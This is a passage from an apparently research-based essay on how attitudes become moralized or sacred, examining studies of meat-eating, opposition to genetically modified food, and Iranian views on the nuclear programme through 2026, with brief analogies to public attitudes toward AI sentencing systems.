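Emotions and piggybacking were the most consistent predictors of moralization. When Feinberg and colleagues entered all the factors together in the first and third studies, only these two still mattered. In the first study, students with stronger emotions at one survey moralized more at the next, about five weeks later, after controlling for how much they already moralized (b = 0.30 and 0.36). Piggybacking also predicted more moralization (b = 0.21), while tastiness predicted less (b = -0.14). The piggybacking result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because asking whether meat makes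 a person think about their moral values is similar to asking whether meat is a moral issue for them. Feinberg and colleagues reply that the two measures correlated only moderately at first (r = 0.37 to 0.43).

In all three studies, the moralizers' average score rose in roughly a straight line, and a curve fit the scores no better. Feinberg and colleagues conclude that moralization is gradual. But if each person had changed suddenly, some after the first video and some after the third, the average would also have climbed steadily. With three or four measurements of about fifty people per study, we can't reliably distinguish slow conversions from sudden ones at different times.

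Another weakness is that many participants dropped out, and those who stayed for seven sessions about animal suffering may be unusual. In the third study, 912 people qualified and 350 finished. Most dropouts left before completing the first set of videos, and the researchers found no clear pattern in who left. None of the studies included a comparison group that saw nothing about animals, so some of the change could have come from repeatedly answering moral questions about meat.

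Most participants did not come to moralize meat more. In the second study, 136 people moralized it slightly less by the end, compared with 57 who moralized it more. The first group was also larger in the third study, though the published group sizes add up to only 288 of the 350 participants, so at least one of those sizes is probably wrong. Feinberg and colleagues attribute the decreases to reactance. That may be too strong a word, since these participants' scores started near the bottom of the scale and fell by only 0.05 points from one survey to the next. Still, the average score in the third study rose only from 1.43 to 1.56 after about half an hour of the most upsetting footage the researchers could find.

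The people who changed tended to already care about being moral. On a five-point measure of how central traits such as kindness were to a person's sense of self, each additional point nearly tripled the odds of becoming a moralizer.

### Which images work

Slaughterhouse footage is both disgusting and obviously about meat, so these studies can't show whether disgust alone would have been enough. Wisneski and Skitka (2017), in *Moralization Through Moral Shock*, separated the two in experiments on abortion. Pictures of fetuses strengthened moral conviction about abortion when they were shown for 250 milliseconds, long enough to be recognized. Equally bloody pictures of animal abuse did not, and neither did pictures of fetuses shown for 14 milliseconds. *Attitude Moralization* reports that even pictures shown that briefly aroused some disgust, because people who had just seen them rated abstract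 paintings as more disgusting, so disgust alone was not enough. The recognizable pictures did not make abortion seem more important to people, so the effect was specific to morality.

Later results are mixed. In a preregistered study, *The roles of disgust and harm perception in political attitude moralization*, Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan (2020) tried to moralize political attitudes by making people disgusted or angry. Moral conviction did not change, but people became angry and not disgusted, so the study was a poor test of disgust. In a further analysis, perceived harm predicted moralization over time, while disgust, anger and sadness did not, which is the reverse of the earlier finding. A survey panel during the 2012 US presidential election had supported the earlier view. Enthusiasm for one candidate and hostility to the other predicted growing moral conviction about them, while beliefs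 about the harm they would do in office did not. In *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, reading about a group action that was likely to cause conflict raised moral conviction slightly (b = 0.17), and negative moral emotions accounted for the effect.

Research on meat may reconcile some of these findings. In the third study by Feinberg and colleagues, people who came to believe that farm animals suffer moralized meat more, but emotions and piggybacking entirely explained the link. Perhaps harm changes people's moral views only once they feel something about it or connect it with a principle they hold, and a statistic about the number of chickens killed each year can fail to prompt either response.

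### Pleasure, convenience and excuses

Pleasure has the best support of all the pulls in the model. People who found meat tastier moralized it less in all three studies. The evidence for conformity is poor. Participants in the third study who felt that others expected them to eat meat moralized it slightly more, possibly because they noticed the pressure only after they had begun to have doubts. People who believed that eating meat is natural moralized it only slightly less.

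Some excuses may keep people from acting on a moral judgement they have already made. Among participants who didn't think they needed meat to survive, those who moralized eating it more were much more willing to become vegetarian. Among participants who thought they did need it, the link was less than half as strong. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier experiment and again found that people are motivated to deny that food animals have minds, although the effect was slightly weaker than in the original.

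Moralizers in the third study rated their likelihood of becoming vegetarian at 2.28 on a five-point scale. They were far more willing to eat less factory-farmed meat (4.24), and even the decreasers were fairly willing to do that (3.22). The moral view had less influence when acting on it would be inconvenient every day, and people who rely on a useful AI system may be similarly reluctant to restrict it.

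Moral appeals can also put off the people who like meat most. In *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026), an appeal to animal welfare made people more eager to buy plant-based meat only if they were not very attached to meat.

The three moralization studies did not track participants after the videos ended. Feinberg and colleagues speculate that there may be a threshold after which a person can hardly turn back, and eating meat seems wrong to them in the way that stealing from a child does. Moral reasons seem to help people stick to a diet. *Beyond the Choice of What You Put in Your Mouth*, a review of research on veganism, cites a study in which ethical concern was the most common aid to sticking with a diet, at 51.6%.

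But people who give up meat can still be tempted by it. Finkhäuser, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling pushed and feeling pulled*, followed 808 German and Dutch students for seven months. Meat-eaters with mixed feelings about meat ate less of it over time, mainly when their doubts concerned farm animals, sustainability or their social surroundings. Vegetarians and vegans with mixed feelings were more likely to lapse when they were thinking about how good meat tastes. Some of them may have given up meat for their health, so the study doesn't rule out a threshold for moral vegetarians. But it suggests that the failed prediction from 1997 was important, because someone who still likes meat can be drawn back to it.

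### Why the culture has not followed

A Gallup poll cited by Rozin and colleagues estimated that there were about 9 million American vegetarians in 1985, a little under 4% of the population. Feinberg and colleagues cite roughly 3% for vegetarians and vegans together in 2008. Gallup's later polls put vegetarians at 6% of adults in 1999, 5% in 2018 and 4% in 2023, when 1% called themselves vegan. These differences are within the polls' margins of error, and the surveys did not all ask the same question, but there is no sign of growth.

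These figures probably understate moralization, because some people who think eating meat is wrong still eat it, although the figures also include people who avoid meat for their health. Feinberg and colleagues found no data on how many Americans see meat as a moral issue, so the moral view may have spread further than the diet. The share of vegetarians can also stay flat while many individuals moralize meat, if about as many vegetarians lapse each year as meat-eaters convert.

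Feinberg and colleagues hypothesize that the change could spread from person to person. A few early moralizers refuse the meat dish at a family meal, some of their relatives start to wonder about it, and those relatives influence others. Eventually the moral view becomes so common that the remaining people adopt it just to fit in. Forty years of flat figures suggest that if such a tipping point exists, the United States is far from it.

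Smoking was easier to moralize than eating meat because even in 1965 most American adults did not smoke, so a majority could condemn and restrict the habit without giving anything up. More than nine in ten people eat meat and would have to condemn their own behavior. Office workers who breathed a colleague's smoke could also complain to the manager or vote for a local ban, while a pig can do neither, and its interests count only if people decide that they should. In both respects, a judge's veto over an AI sentencing system looks more like smoking than like meat, since most citizens could support it without changing their habits and the defendants are human.

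Meat avoidance has also lacked strong groups or institutions to spread it. When Rozin and colleagues wrote, the only official support they could point to was dietary advice to limit meat for health. Families might have passed the practice on instead, but researchers still know little about how children's views form. *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, which compared people of different ages, calls for studies that follow the same children into adolescence, when learning how farms work may change what they think of eating animals. In India, by contrast, Hindu and Jain traditions have taught abstention from meat for many centuries, and festivals, family kitchens and purity rules support it.

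American law restricts how farmers treat animals more than it restricts eating them. In 2018, California's voters banned the sale of pork, veal and eggs from animals kept in very small enclosures, and the Supreme Court let the ban stand in 2023. The law does not limit how much pork people can buy, but it requires that the sow had room to turn around.

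## Genetically modified food

Many Americans say that genetically modified (GM) food should be prohibited whatever its benefits, but most of them probably eat it regularly. Unlike people who refuse meat on moral grounds, who can usually tell when they are served it, opponents of GM food often can't tell when they are eating it.

Genetic modification changes an organism's genes directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, mainly soybeans and corn that tolerate weedkiller or resist insects. That year the British government also admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, so the public had little trust in official assurances about food when the first GM soybeans reached Europe. Greenpeace campaigned against the shipments, newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets removed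 GM ingredients from their own brands. Prince Charles told an organic farming association that mixing genes in this way "takes us into areas that should be left to God". Taipei Times (2003) recalled the speech but suggested that few opponents would object in such religious terms and that most were anxious about unknown long-term effects. According to Transparency Policy, the European Union approved no new GM products between 1998 and May 2004.

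### Counting absolute opponents

*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a summer 2013 survey of Americans who matched the national population in age, gender and income. The researchers recruited 1,022 people online and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, adapted from Baron and Spranca's work on protected values. They counted as absolute opponents if they opposed the practice and wanted it banned "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

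Another 56 people said both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be prohibited regardless, and the researchers excluded them. Of the remaining 803, 515 (64%) were opponents, and 366 of those were absolute opponents (71% of opponents and 46% of the 803).

Dislike of big agricultural companies cannot fully explain these answers. Scott and colleagues point out that campaigners also opposed golden rice, which nonprofit organizations developed to prevent vitamin A deficiency among poor people. Political ideology also explained little.

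### Disgust or fear?

The survey also asked participants to imagine people eating GM food, such as tomatoes with inserted genes that keep them fresh for longer. Absolute opponents rated their disgust at 5.48 on a nine-point scale, other opponents at 4.42 and supporters at 2.62. When the researchers analysed disgust and anger together, only disgust distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents. Only anger distinguished the two groups when the issue was a fishing method that kills dolphins, which 72% of participants opposed absolutely.

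In three of the four stories, people felt more disgust when the character did not know that the food was modified. Scott and colleagues had not predicted this, and suspect that participants were reacting to deception by the seller. If so, some of what participants called disgust was a response to dishonesty rather than to the food itself.

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, questioned whether people who call something disgusting mean disgust. In one session, 130 University of Pennsylvania students rated how disgusting they found seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog poop or shaking a sweaty hand. In another, three weeks earlier or later, they rated specific reactions to the events, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, they answered a seemingly unrelated survey about GM food, nuclear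 power and stem cell research.

The general disgust ratings predicted absolute opposition to GM food (r = 0.25), which supports the original finding. But nausea, gagging and loss of appetite together did not predict it (r = 0.03), while feeling creeped out did (r = 0.25). Royzman and colleagues treat feeling creeped out as a form of fear, an unease about a threat that may or may not be real. Students who wanted absolute restrictions on GM food also tended to want them on nuclear power and stem cell research, so they may have been wary of new technology in general.

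Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, replied that disgust is a defence against disease and does not always involve the mouth. Only one of the seven events, finding mould on leftovers, was related to eating. They also argued that feeling creeped out by sores or cockroaches may be part of avoiding infection and not a kind of fear. In their own survey of 1,559 Americans, Germans and French people, participants imagined someone eating a GM apple or GM salmon and chose a face that matched their reaction. For the salmon, 31% chose a disgusted face and 20% a frightened one. The difference was smaller for the apple (23% and 19%).

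In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) showed how much reports of disgust at genetically modified food depend on the answers offered. They divided 922 online participants into three groups and asked what they felt when thinking about genetic engineering for food. When the only choices were angry and disgusted, 62% chose disgusted. When there were twelve choices, 3% chose "grossed out", and absolute opponents mostly chose suspicious (27%), worried (22%) or bothered (16%). When people wrote down their thoughts in their own words, fewer than 2% used a word for disgust, and 14% mentioned any emotion.

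Both sides could be right about different situations. Picturing someone eating modified salmon may well cause some disgust, while thinking about genetic engineering as a policy mostly causes worry or little reaction. The reaction to policy seems more relevant to predicting how firm the opposition is, because the survey question that defines absolute opposition is about policy. Evidence of safety should also reduce worry more readily than disgust, though none of these studies tested that.

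### Refusing benefits that people don't believe in

The word "absolute" may also be misleading. Gray and Schein (2016) argue in *No Absolutism Here* that the survey asked people to imagine GM food with great benefits and hardly any risk, which opponents don't believe is possible. Gray and Schein compare this to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but they would be thinking of the harm to children and could not imagine what the benefits might be.

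Gray and Schein reanalysed the 2013 data and found that absolute opponents' support for legal restrictions depended heavily on how risky they thought GM food was (b = 0.56). The link was weaker among other opponents (b = 0.41), the opposite of what would be expected if absolute opponents ignored consequences. Disgust had no clear effect among absolute opponents once the analysis included perceived risk and anger.

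This does not refute the original study, because a person can refuse every trade-off and also believe that GM food is dangerous. People who already object to GM food may also exaggerate its risks. But Cusimano and colleagues read what participants had written and found that 60% of absolute opponents were thinking only about harm and risk. Many had apparently agreed to a statement about minor risks while thinking of major ones.

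So the same answer can come from someone who holds a sacred value and would reject even a harmless crop that saved lives, and from someone who doesn't hold one but doubts that such a crop could exist. The question about the judge's veto has the same weakness. Someone who says that courts should never let a sentencing system have the last word, "no matter how great the benefits", may just doubt that the system will ever be more accurate than a judge, and might change their mind if it were.

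Some people may also agree with extreme statements just to show which side they are on. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, surveyed 636 Germans, of whom 76% opposed GM crops to some degree. Opponents agreed on average with 2.29 of three absolutist statements. Supporters agreed on average with 1.42 of three mirror-image statements, one of which was that GM crops should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. It is unlikely that many Germans hold GM crops sacred, so some of these supporters may only have been showing their side.

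### Naming the benefit

A better test tells people exactly what the benefit is. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 49 people to imagine being American regulators deciding whether to approve a new GM wheat. The possible benefits included cheaper wheat and a halving of child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches in one in a million people who ate the wheat to the extinction of several wild species. Participants rated their willingness to approve the wheat at different probabilities of benefit and harm, and then said whether such harm could ever be acceptable.

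The researchers counted a value as protected if a participant said the wheat was acceptable only with no harm at all, or was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often participants had approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Cases with a protected value | Cases without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
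| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

People who gave the absolute answer were much more reluctant to approve the wheat, but they still weighed probabilities. Some may have treated a chance of 1 in 10 million as zero, which would make their answers less contradictory, but this is a weaker explanation for the 28% who accepted a risk a hundred times greater. Only 4% of answers rejected the wheat even if it did no harm, so hardly anyone objected to the wheat for its own sake.

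In another experiment in the same paper, participants had to think of a benefit that would justify actions such as child labour and logging. The share of absolute answers about those actions fell from 48% to 34%, while it hardly changed for actions they had not been asked to reconsider. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That describes only some of their participants, because about a third of the answers were still absolute after the exercise.

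Scott and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tried to persuade opponents. In a pilot study with 355 online workers, 35% were absolute opponents when they answered before reading ten arguments for GM food, and 29% when they answered afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Absolute opponents found even the arguments about blindness and hunger unconvincing. They could disbelieve those arguments, whereas participants in the wheat experiment had to take the benefits as given. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported in a conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, that opposition responded specifically to arguments against people's moral objections.

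The survey question still identifies opponents with stronger views, even if many of them would accept some trade-off. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, used it with 1,599 people and classed 81% of American opponents, 87% of German opponents and 93% of French opponents as absolute. These absolute opponents were less willing than other opponents to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it.

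### What people ate and voted for

In 2013, when nearly half of the survey's participants wanted a ban, American farmers grew GM varieties on about 90 percent of their corn and soybean land. Much of that harvest becomes animal feed or fuel, and the rest goes into oils, syrups and starches. The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* cites an estimate that 70 to 80 percent of foods eaten in the United States contain GM ingredients.

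This doesn't prove that opponents are insincere. In 2013, more than half of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology, and people can't avoid an ingredient they don't know about. Baron and Leshner add that people who discover they have violated their own value may regret what they did and keep the value. But shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food could buy organic, since organic rules forbid genetic engineering. Organic products make up only about 6% of American food sales. They cost more, so many absolute opponents were presumably unwilling or unable to pay the difference.

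The results were not much stronger in voting, which costs people nothing. California voters rejected mandatory labels for GM food in 2012, and Washington state voters did the same in November 2013, a few months after the survey. Both votes were close, and food and seed companies had spent heavily on advertising against the labels. In 2016, Congress passed a national labelling law that lets companies use a code shoppers scan with a phone instead of printing the information on the packet.

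From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold a tomato purée labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes, for less than ordinary purée. It sold well despite the label until the public campaign against GM food grew, and the supermarkets then withdrew it. In Germany, Jauernig and colleagues asked opponents of GM food whether they would give five euros to a group campaigning against GM crops. Only 35% said yes, even though the donation was hypothetical.

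### European law

European governments have restricted GM farming far more than the American government has. The European Union currently authorizes only one GM crop for cultivation, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain. A 2015 law let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and 17 of them used it to exclude GM crops from their whole territory. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soybeans a year for animal feed, and the resulting meat, milk and eggs need no GM label.

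Newer techniques such as CRISPR can edit a plant's existing genes without adding any from another species. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that edited plants fall under the same strict rules as older GM crops. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to loosen those rules. The deal treats edited plants much like conventional ones if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes, and requires a label on their seed but not on the food. Other edited plants, and any that tolerate weedkiller, remain under the GM rules.

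Supporters of the change argued that edited crops could cope better with drought and need less pesticide. If European law had treated genetic engineering as forbidden in itself, these benefits would not have counted. The deal still gives some weight to naturalness, since the lighter rules depend on whether a genetic change could have occurred without genetic engineering.

### How the opposition spread and lasted

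GM food became controversial in Europe because unfamiliar crops arrived during a crisis of trust over beef, not because the food had injured anyone. A case study by Sentience Institute also concludes that unrelated safety incidents can turn people against a technology, and describes the opposition as part of a broader radicalization. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes much of the difference between the two continents to changes in how European politicians handled risk. Campaigners could also use a form of moral piggybacking, connecting the crops with principles many people already held, such as respect for nature or for God's creation.

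Environmental groups, organic farmers and newspapers publicized the objection, but supermarkets may have mattered as much, because a few large chains could stop selling GM ingredients to millions of households without waiting for a law. American campaigners had less time because farmers and food companies were using the crops before most people had heard of them. A ban would have required rebuilding much of the food industry.

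European opposition developed quickly, and approvals stopped about two years after the first large shipments. The opposition has lasted, though perhaps more as an opinion than a concern. Jauernig and colleagues report that only 27% of Europeans named GM food as a main worry in a 2019 survey on food safety, while three-quarters of the Germans in their own study still opposed it.

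## Iran's nuclear programme

Psychologists asked Iranians to judge a hypothetical deal in which Iran gave up its nuclear programme, and tested whether adding 40 billion dollars would produce a backfire effect, making people more opposed to the deal. This offer was specific, whereas most surveys of GM food asked about benefits only in general terms. Earlier evidence for the backfire effect came from old disputes over land and holy places, but Iran's programme had been a major international controversy for only about seven years.

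### An inalienable right

Enriching uranium means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 percent and weapons need about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran's nuclear programme began in the 1950s under the Shah, with American help, so it originally had no connection with the Islamic Republic that replaced him in 1979. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The next year, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, so the government was evidently still willing to bargain.

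Iran's position hardened in 2005, the year Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president. It resumed enrichment in early 2006, and that April Ahmadinejad announced the first success at a televised ceremony where dancers held up vials of uranium. The government then made 9 April a National Day of Nuclear Technology. In February 2007 Iranian leaders vowed not to "retreat one iota", and a year later they vowed that they would "never ever" compromise. In September 2009 the foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, ruled out any compromise over "the Iranian nation's inalienable right" to a nuclear capability.

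The phrase "inalienable right" comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Iran joined. The treaty recognizes such a right to peaceful nuclear energy, though it does not mention enrichment. A lawyer could use the phrase without holding anything sacred. Iran's government gave it more emotional force by comparing the dispute to the nationalization of the country's British-owned oil industry in 1951, after which Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister. The historian Janet Afary told Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues that the government had made "a conscious effort" to link the two (*Emerging sacred values*, 2009). This is moral piggybacking, since Iranians who already believed that foreigners had no right to their oil could apply the same principle to uranium.

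### Eight people and 40 billion dollars

Dehghani and colleagues began with a pilot study of 75 Iranians, nearly all with university degrees. The online survey was in English, and participants passed it on to people they knew. On Baron and Spranca's four-option question, 52% said that Iran should give up its nuclear programme only if the benefits were great enough. Another 11% (eight people) said it should not do so no matter how great the benefits were.

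Half the participants then read a deal in which Iran would give up the programme and the United States would drastically reduce its military aid to Israel. The other half read the same deal, except that the European Union would also pay Iran 40 billion dollars. Because the subject was politically sensitive, participants predicted how the Iranian people would react instead of giving their own opinion. Among the eight who held the programme sacred, those who read the deal with the payment predicted more anger and less approval. Everyone else's predictions were about the same for both deals.

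The researchers think this happens because a payment reminds people of the taboo against putting a price on a sacred thing. But people might simply find the payment suspicious, so the researchers also asked how misleading the deal seemed. Controlling for the answers did not change the results.

Still, only about four of the eight people read each deal. The difference in their predictions of anger was 4.65 standard deviations, far larger than most effects in psychology. Dehghani and colleagues defended the result by noting that a small sample needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. That is true, but for the same reason, small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect.

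### Adding a payment or a threat

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, repeated the test in Farsi with many more people, and asked about nuclear energy and nuclear weapons separately. In the energy experiment, 1,418 Iranians answered the four-option question, and 14% said that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy however great the benefits. Each participant then read one of three deals:

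- **Plain exchange:** Iran and Israel both give up their nuclear energy programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations.
- **Payment:** The same exchange, and the United Nations also gives Iran 40 billion dollars.
- **Threat:** The same exchange, but the United Nations will impose additional sanctions if Iran refuses.

Participants rated how much they would approve of the deal and predicted how angry the Iranian people would be if the government accepted it. The payment and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers combined them and compared them with the plain exchange. Adding a payment or threat lowered approval and raised predicted anger among participants who held the programme sacred, but made no difference among the others.

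In the weapons experiment, 579 people answered the same questions about a nuclear weapons programme. A similar share (13%) held it sacred. They disliked the deals more than other participants did, but neither the payment nor the threat increased their dislike.

| | Pilot | Nuclear energy | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 | 1,418 | 579 |
| Held the programme sacred | 8 (11%) | 193 (14%) | 75 (13%) |
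| Their approval after a payment or threat | Lower (p = 0.054) | Lower (p = 0.04, one-tailed) | No clear change |
| Anger they predicted after a payment or threat | Higher (p = 0.0008) | Higher (p = 0.013) | No clear change |

The energy result for approval is fragile. It relies on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08, which most psychologists would not count as significant. A direct test of whether people who held the programme sacred responded differently from everyone else gives better evidence (p = 0.027 for approval and 0.003 for anger). The anger result is stronger, but it measures the anger participants expected other people to feel. The effects were much smaller than in the pilot. If roughly equal numbers read each deal, the published statistics imply differences of about 0.3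 standard deviations in approval and 0.4 in anger.

It is also odd that people who did not hold the programme sacred were indifferent to the 40 billion dollars that one deal paid Iran, since they should have preferred that deal. They may have thought the sum, a little over 500 dollars for each Iranian, was too small to matter, or they may not have taken an imaginary United Nations payment seriously. The experiment therefore shows a modest difference between people who disliked the payment and people who were indifferent to it, but not that money would persuade the second group.

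### Why energy and not weapons?

Dehghani and colleagues had only weak evidence for their conclusion that the backfire effect was specific to nuclear energy. Only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the programme sacred, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as the one they found for energy. When they compared the two experiments directly, the difference in the backfire effect was not significant for anger (p = 0.07) or approval (p = 0.55).

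Their explanation is still plausible, because participants agreed more strongly that Iran should produce its own nuclear energy than its own nuclear weapons. They also saw nuclear energy as more necessary for Iran to be respected, more of a religious duty and more valuable to the nation. On this reading, giving up nuclear energy for money would mean selling part of the country's sovereignty.

The government had also told Iranians that the programme was only for energy, and the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had declared the use of nuclear weapons *haram* (forbidden by Islam), as Dehghani and colleagues note. The 13% in the weapons experiment are therefore puzzling, because they refused to give up a programme that Iran officially did not have. Some of them may have meant only that Iran should not give in to foreign pressure. As with GM food, people with different attitudes may have chosen the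 same absolute answer. A backfire test could help to tell them apart, and researchers could use the same design to study attitudes to AI.

### Who held the programme sacred

People who held the programme sacred tended to be closer to the government. About 26% of participants who preferred the Islamic Republic's flag held it sacred, compared with 8% of those who preferred the lion-and-sun flag used before the revolution. The share was 15% among Iranians in Iran and 10% among those abroad. Within Iran, it was 18% in more rural provinces and 13% in urban areas such as Tehran and Isfahan. People who held the programme sacred were also more religious and somewhat more nationalistic.

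Dehghani and colleagues suggest that many of these people had little access to Western media and heard more of the government's rhetoric. If so, the state spread the claim effectively through broadcasters, schools and Friday sermons. But loyal supporters may have adopted the position simply because it was the government's. No survey measured the sacred value before the rhetoric began, so we don't know whether the speeches created it or expressed something people already felt.

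The 14% figure is also a poor estimate for the whole country. The researchers recruited participants through email lists and advertisements on Iranian websites. In the energy experiment, 83% were men, 76% had at least a bachelor's degree and 44% lived abroad. Because the value was more common in rural provinces, a representative sample might well have produced a higher figure.

Even a small minority can matter if it includes the people who make decisions. Dehghani and colleagues see real-life confirmation of the backfire effect in Iran's decisions to increase its uranium output and plan new enrichment sites as sanctions tightened. However, a government that wanted a stronger negotiating position would have done the same.

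### Ritual and threat

Friday prayers may have helped make Iran's nuclear programme sacred, as well as spreading the government's message. Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012), in *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, propose that a community can make an ordinary preference sacred by including it in religious ritual, and that this happens more when the community feels threatened. In 2010 a senior police commander told worshippers at Friday prayers in Tehran that foreign powers wanted to use economic pressure to cause chaos and riots. The economics minister compared the sanctions to a boycott that the Prophet Muhammad and his followers had suffered.

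Sheikh and colleagues tested the idea in three studies outside Iran. They first showed 334 Americans 31 pairs of opposing statements, on subjects from belief in God to preferring a Mac or a PC, and asked whether any amount of money would make them switch sides. People who prayed and attended services more often also tended to refuse more often, even on subjects unrelated to religion, but the correlation was tiny (r = 0.10). Disgust sensitivity did not predict refusal, although Rozin's work might suggest that it would. The average participant refused on 22 of the 31 pairs, so the measure probably counted many opinions that people would actually give up for enough money.

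In the next study, 56 people in New York answered questions about their religious practice either before or after a shorter list of statements. Those who answered the religious questions first held more values sacred (15.9 on average, compared with 13.5). This is some evidence that thinking about ritual leads people to treat more values as sacred, but the sample was small and the result was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.03).

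The third study is the most relevant to Iran because it took place during a national conflict. Researchers interviewed 600 Palestinian children and adolescents in 2006, 2007 and 2008, asking how often they prayed and went to a mosque and whether Palestinians must always fear for their safety. In 2011 they asked whether Palestinians could ever give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, give up the right of refugees to return or recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel. More than 84% refused each compromise, however great the benefits.

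On two of the three issues, the link between taking part in ritual and holding a claim sacred depended on how threatened young people felt. This interaction was clear for East Jerusalem (p = 0.004), borderline for the right of return (p = 0.05) and absent for recognizing Israel (p = 0.55). For East Jerusalem, the published coefficients imply that among those who felt highly threatened, about 96% of frequent participants held the claim sacred, compared with 88% of less frequent participants. Among those who felt less threatened, the figures were 84% and 88%.

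The researchers measured ritual and threat years before they measured sacred values, which makes it less likely that the values caused the answers about ritual. But they asked about the values only once, so they could not observe them forming. Applying the theory to Iran also takes some guesswork, because the Iranian experiments found only that people who held the programme sacred were more religious, not that prayer had made it sacred.

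### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, although its leaders had seemed to rule this out. It agreed to enrich uranium only to a low level, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia.

The sacred rhetoric may still have been sincere. Iran kept the right to enrich on its own soil, and its leaders could present the agreement as international recognition of that right. The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* describes an argument by Scott Atran and Jeremy Ginges that sincere apologies and shows of respect can make people more flexible over sacred values and open the way to material bargaining. Accepting Iranian enrichment may have had this effect. But the government was clearly sensitive to quantity, since it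 bargained over how much uranium to enrich and for how long, and refused only to stop altogether.

The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined the attack by bombing Iran's enrichment sites.

### Polls after the bombing

For *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025) surveyed 1,000 Iranians by landline a few months after the war. They asked which American demands Iran could accept in return for the lifting of sanctions.

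| Demand | Acceptable | Depends on the rest of the deal | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits like those of 2015, with an end date | 21% | 56% | 21% |
| The same limits, made permanent | 7% | 33% | 57% |
| A permanent end to enrichment | 4% | 20% | 75% |
| A much shorter range for Iran's missiles | 2% | 12% | 83% |

The 75% who refused to end enrichment cannot be compared directly with the 14% from 2010, because the question behind the 75% named one particular benefit rather than asking about every possible one. Respondents opposed limiting missiles even more firmly than ending enrichment, which suggests a practical motive, since they had obvious reasons to want both after an attack. Seven in ten supported a regional group whose members would share enrichment facilities and reject nuclear weapons, so many Iranians seem open to arrangements that don't end enrichment.

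Another survey from the same weeks suggests the opposite. For *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), the Dutch-based research foundation GAMAAN surveyed about 30,000 people in Iran online. It found that 47% agreed that the Islamic Republic should stop enriching uranium to prevent another war, and 36% disagreed. Only 22% had been deeply upset by the destruction of nuclear facilities, while 73% had been deeply upset by civilian deaths. If most Iranians had held the programme sacred, more of them should have been upset when foreign bombs destroyed it.

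The surveys differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. GAMAAN recruited people through a tool for evading internet censorship, which probably attracted critics of the government, whereas people surveyed by landline may have been wary of criticizing it to a stranger. Respondents were also offered different things in return, and most people value avoiding a war more than ending sanctions. Avoiding a war may also be easier to treat as a tragic trade-off, with lives at stake on both sides.

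The telephone polls also show the state's limits as a carrier of the prohibition. Khamenei held that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, but the share of Iranians who agreed fell from 71% in 2014 to 47% in 2025. Support for developing both nuclear power and atomic bombs rose from 36% in 2022 to 51%. Among people who wanted religious teachings to influence policy "a lot", 61% thought Islam allowed nuclear weapons. Gallagher and colleagues connect the growing support for weapons with Iranians' fear of Israel. That fear apparently outweighed the government's prohibition, even among people who might have been expected to defend it.

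### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and an airstrike killed Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, but according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures makes the decisions. A ceasefire followed in April, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to reach an agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the deadline.

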